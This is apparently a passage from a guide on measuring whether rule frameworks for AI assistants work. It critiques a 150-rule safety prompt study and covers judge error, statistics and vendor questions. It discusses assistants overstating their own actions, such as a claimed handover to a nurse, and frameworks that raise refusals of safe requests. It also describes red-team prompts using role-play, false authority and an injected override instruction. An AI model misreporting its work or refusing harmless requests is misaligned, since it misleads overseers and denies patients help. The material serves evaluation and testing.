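The assistant's account of its own work is only a claim. If it writes "I have passed this to a nurse", the manager should look for the transfer in the booking system's log, which the assistant can't edit. Dhuri based all his verdicts on such records.

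For rules that need judgement, the clinic will probably use an AI judge, and the choice of judge can be the largest source of uncertainty in the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined safety scores for 141 replies. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the judges' disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. In his tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored such choices.

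Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, re-scored models' stored replies with two more judges. One model's compliance score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A vendor's claim of "95% compliance" therefore means little unless the vendor names the judge. Comparisons between versions are safer if the same judges score every version under the same instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges sometimes changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning.

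Judges shouldn't know which version produced a reply. The reply itself may reveal this, for instance if the framework makes the assistant begin with "Safety check passed". The clinic can remove such phrases before the judges see the replies.

People still have to check the judge. Nepal and colleagues accepted an AI coder only if it agreed with their human coders nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a small sample labelled by people to correct a large one labelled by a judge. If the judge catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good replies, a true failure rate of *r* will appear as *f* + (*s* − *f*)*r*. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a perfect assistant appears to fail 5% of the time, and a true fall from 7% to 4% appears as a fall from 11% to 8.4%. The manager can solve the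 formula for *r*. Feng and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the estimates of *s* and *f*.

### Each kind of rule, and what it costs

The manager should report the results for each rule separately, alongside results for the useful work the rule might damage. Average compliance of 80% across the clinic's five rules could mean that the assistant always breaks the one about doses.

| Rule | Kind | Evidence that it works | Possible harm |
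|---|---|---|---|
| Reply limit | Countable | Replies of at most 100 words | Replies that leave out the time of the appointment |
| AI statement | Added-step | The statement appears in the first reply | Patients who get no answer to their first question |
| No dosage advice | Restraint | No dose when a patient asks for one | Refusals to mention the 400 mg packet |
| Handover | Restraint | A logged transfer when a patient mentions symptoms | Harmless messages that take up the nurse's time |
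| Candour | Dispositional | Admissions of ignorance when information is missing | Doubts about opening hours that the assistant knows |

If the manager judges the five rules separately and none has any effect, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The manager can reduce this risk by choosing the most important rule before the test or by setting a stricter threshold for each rule.

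The last column is essential because a framework can reduce failures simply by making the assistant refuse more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general willingness to refuse. The prompts mainly changed the willingness. By their figures, switching an average model from a prompt that favours answering to one that favours refusing would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, but also refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A test with only unsafe requests would show just the improvement. (The three most advanced models answered at most 30 requests each, so the finding rests mostly on openly available ones.)

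A rule may bring no benefit even if the model follows it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), four coding agents generally followed the instructions in projects' rules files. They ran more tests, explored more of the code and cost more to run, but their success rate didn't change significantly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes adherence, which shows that the treatment was delivered, from outcomes, which show whether it helped.

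A finding of "no harm" should include the size of harm the test could have missed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness from rules files, but its sample could rule out only gains above about 10 to 15 percentage points. A clinic that tests 40 bookings and sees no problem has a similarly wide margin of uncertainty.

### Testing again after an update

A framework's effect depends on the model. One set of instructions in Giampieri's study raised the success rate by 66.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 5.6 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, an increase that could be due to chance. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions without the instructions. A certificate based on the Haiku result would have become misleading as soon as someone switched to Sonnet 5.

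The clinic can keep its test messages and resend them after every update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares old and new answers to the same questions, measures the noise by comparing two samples from an unchanged model, and sets in advance how large a change would matter. For example, the manager might decide beforehand to return to the old model if dosage failures rise by more than two points.

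### A framework with 150 rules

The Dynamic Behavioral Constraint framework consists of 150 rules for a system prompt. In *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)*, Madan Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan (2026) tested it on three families of models. They had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, generate 260 prompts meant to provoke failures in 30 areas, such as invented citations and leaked personal data. The prompts used tactics such as role-play and false claims of authority. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each reply was a failure, and also gave scores out of 10.

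| Version | Failure rate | Adherence to the 150 rules | "EU AI Act" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7.19% | 8.60 | 7.82 |
| Short safety prompt | 7.15% | 8.61 | 7.89 |
| Full framework | 4.55% | 8.70 | 8.50 |

The first two versions in Madan Mohan and colleagues' test are useful baselines. The first shows how the models behaved without the framework, whereas Bandara's test of supply-chain agents didn't report how well the agents decided without their rules. The second, a short prompt to "be safe, factual, polite", made almost no difference. Further versions each contained one block of rules, and another put an attacker's instruction to override the framework in front of it. That attack raised the failure rate only to 4.83%.

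The study's main result is a 36.8% reduction in risk. The published failure rates give 36.7%, and rounding can explain the difference. In absolute terms, the reduction is 2.64 percentage points, or about 26 fewer failures per 1,000 attacks. The practical benefit depends on how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. If it fails in one conversation in 1,000, the same relative reduction would prevent fewer than four failures per 10,000 conversations.

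The adherence scores are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Models that had never seen the 150 rules already scored 8.60 for following them, and the framework added only 0.10. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.09, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The "EU AI Act" score rose by 0.68, almost seven times as much. It isn't clear what this score measures, because the judges saw replies and much of the Act concerns companies. Rhodes and Singer extracted the duties in the Act's article on transparency and found that only 39.3% were ones a model could obey or break in a single reply. Madan Mohan and colleagues link their rule on demographic bias to Article 10, on data governance, but judges can't tell from a reply how a developer chose its training data. Even with no system prompt, the models scored 7.71 for ISO/IEC 42001, above the study's threshold of 7.0 for an acceptable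 score, although that standard covers an organisation's procedures.

One possible explanation is that the framework made the replies look more compliant. Madan Mohan and colleagues write that its "stamping" displays warnings and explanations more clearly, and they acknowledge that judges may favour text in the framework's style. That preference could also affect the reported failure rate. Suppose that 8% of replies failed in both versions, and that the judges caught 90% of failures in ordinary replies but only 57% of those surrounded by warnings. They would have reported failure rates of 7.2% and 4.6%, almost exactly the published figures, even though the framework had prevented no failures. There is no sign in the study that this happened, but agreement among the judges can't rule it out, and the team left human review for later.

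The study also had no placebo prompt of the same length as the framework. The short prompt contains a few words and the framework contains 150 rules, so the comparison mixes the effects of content and length. The team also didn't measure useful work, even though Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that a long safety prompt could reduce failures by making the models refuse more. The framework worsened results in some areas, including one about hiding uncertainty. Madan Mohan and colleagues suspect that the models expressed doubt as the rules required and the judges marked this as a failure.

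The full set of 150 rules may also be longer than necessary. A block of 19 rules on "integrity protection" seems to have done best by itself, with failure rates below 4% in most of the security-related areas, although the study reports these results only as colour-coded ranges for 14 areas.

### Whether chance could explain the fall

Madan Mohan and colleagues say that they calculated confidence intervals and paired significance tests, but they print neither for the failure rates. A reader can make a rough calculation from the totals. For two independent samples of *n* replies with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

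√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

and *z* is the difference divided by its standard error. By convention, researchers look for a *z* of at least 1.96, which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

The number of replies per version is uncertain. It would be 260 if each prompt went to one model, and 780 if each went to three. No whole number of failures out of 260 or 780 gives 7.19%, so the published rates may be averages over areas or models, and the results below are approximate. Power is the chance that a new test of the same size would reach a *z* of 1.96 if the framework's true effect were 2.64 points.

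| Replies per version | *z* | 95% interval for the reduction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 1.28 | −1.4 to 6.7 points | 25% |
| 780 | 2.22 | 0.3 to 5.0 points | 60% |
| 1,240 | 2.80 | 0.8 to 4.5 points | 80% |

With 260 replies, the fall could easily be due to chance. With 780, it is statistically significant, but this calculation treats the three models' replies to each prompt as independent. If some prompts are harder for every model, a correlation of only 0.15 between those replies would bring *z* just below the threshold of 1.96.

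The last row comes from the standard formula for planning a test with 80% power:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 1,240

A paired test could need far fewer cases, because every version was tested on the same prompts. McNemar's test, one of the methods in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), counts only the prompts on which two versions got different results. With 260 prompts, the published rates correspond to about 19 failures without the framework and 12 with it, but the number of prompts on which the two versions differed could vary widely without changing those totals.

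| Failed only without the framework | Failed only with it | Failed both times | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 12 | 1.6% |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 14% |
| 19 | 12 | 0 | 28% |

In the first case, the framework fixed seven replies and spoiled none. This is fairly good evidence of an effect, and a test would need about 300 prompts for 80% power. In the second, it fixed twelve and spoiled five, and a test would need about 730 prompts for the same power. In the third, there is no overlap, and pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

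Chandrahas had the same problem when he reanalysed a public ranking of models, because only the totals were available. He used an unpaired test and noted that it was conservative, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The test is probably conservative here too, so the low *z* doesn't show that the framework failed. Madan Mohan and colleagues say they are releasing their prompts and evaluation records. If these include the verdict on each reply, anyone could run McNemar's test in a few minutes.

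The results for separate areas are much weaker. Each area has on average about nine prompts, or 26 replies across three models, and about two of those replies would fail without the framework. The study uses a significance threshold of 0.00083 for these comparisons because it makes 60 of them. A result can meet that threshold only if at least 12 replies change in the same direction, which is impossible in an area with two failures to prevent.

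### What to ask a vendor

A buyer can use the same design to question anyone who sells a framework.

| Question | An answer that counts as evidence | An answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What should each rule change? | Situations and expected behaviour, written before the test | A table that links rules to articles of law |
| What happened without the framework, and with a placebo? | Failure rates for the same cases in every version | A compliance rate for the framework alone |
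| How many separate cases were there? | The result of every case, with intervals for the differences | "Reduces risk by 37%" |
| Who scored the replies? | Logs, or blind judges with known error rates against people in each version | The assistant's own report, or agreement among AI judges |
| Which rules fail? | A rate for each rule, including when users press the assistant to break it | An average score |
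| What does it cost in useful work? | Harmless requests refused, tasks completed, time and money | "Users noticed no difference" |
| What stops a forbidden action if the model ignores the text? | A gate, and a record of actions that it blocked in tests | "We instruct the model never to do it" |
| When did you last test it, and on which model? | A date, a model version and a promise to retest after updates | A certificate that is valid for a year |

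A buyer who wants a single figure could use the share of strict rules that the system keeps under adversarial pressure. Rhodes and Singer, who work for a company in this field, recommend this measure because it shows what fails when someone tries to make the system break its rules. A perfect result also needs a sample size. If an assistant passes all of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

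The buyer should write at least some of the test messages, because a vendor can tune its framework to messages it has already seen. For the clinic, sending 300 messages three times to each of the four versions would produce 3,600 short replies. Software can collect these in an afternoon, so most of the expense is paying people to label a sample. A young company may not have all the answers in the table, and "we haven't measured that" is a reasonable reply if the company offers a free trial on the clinic's own messages.
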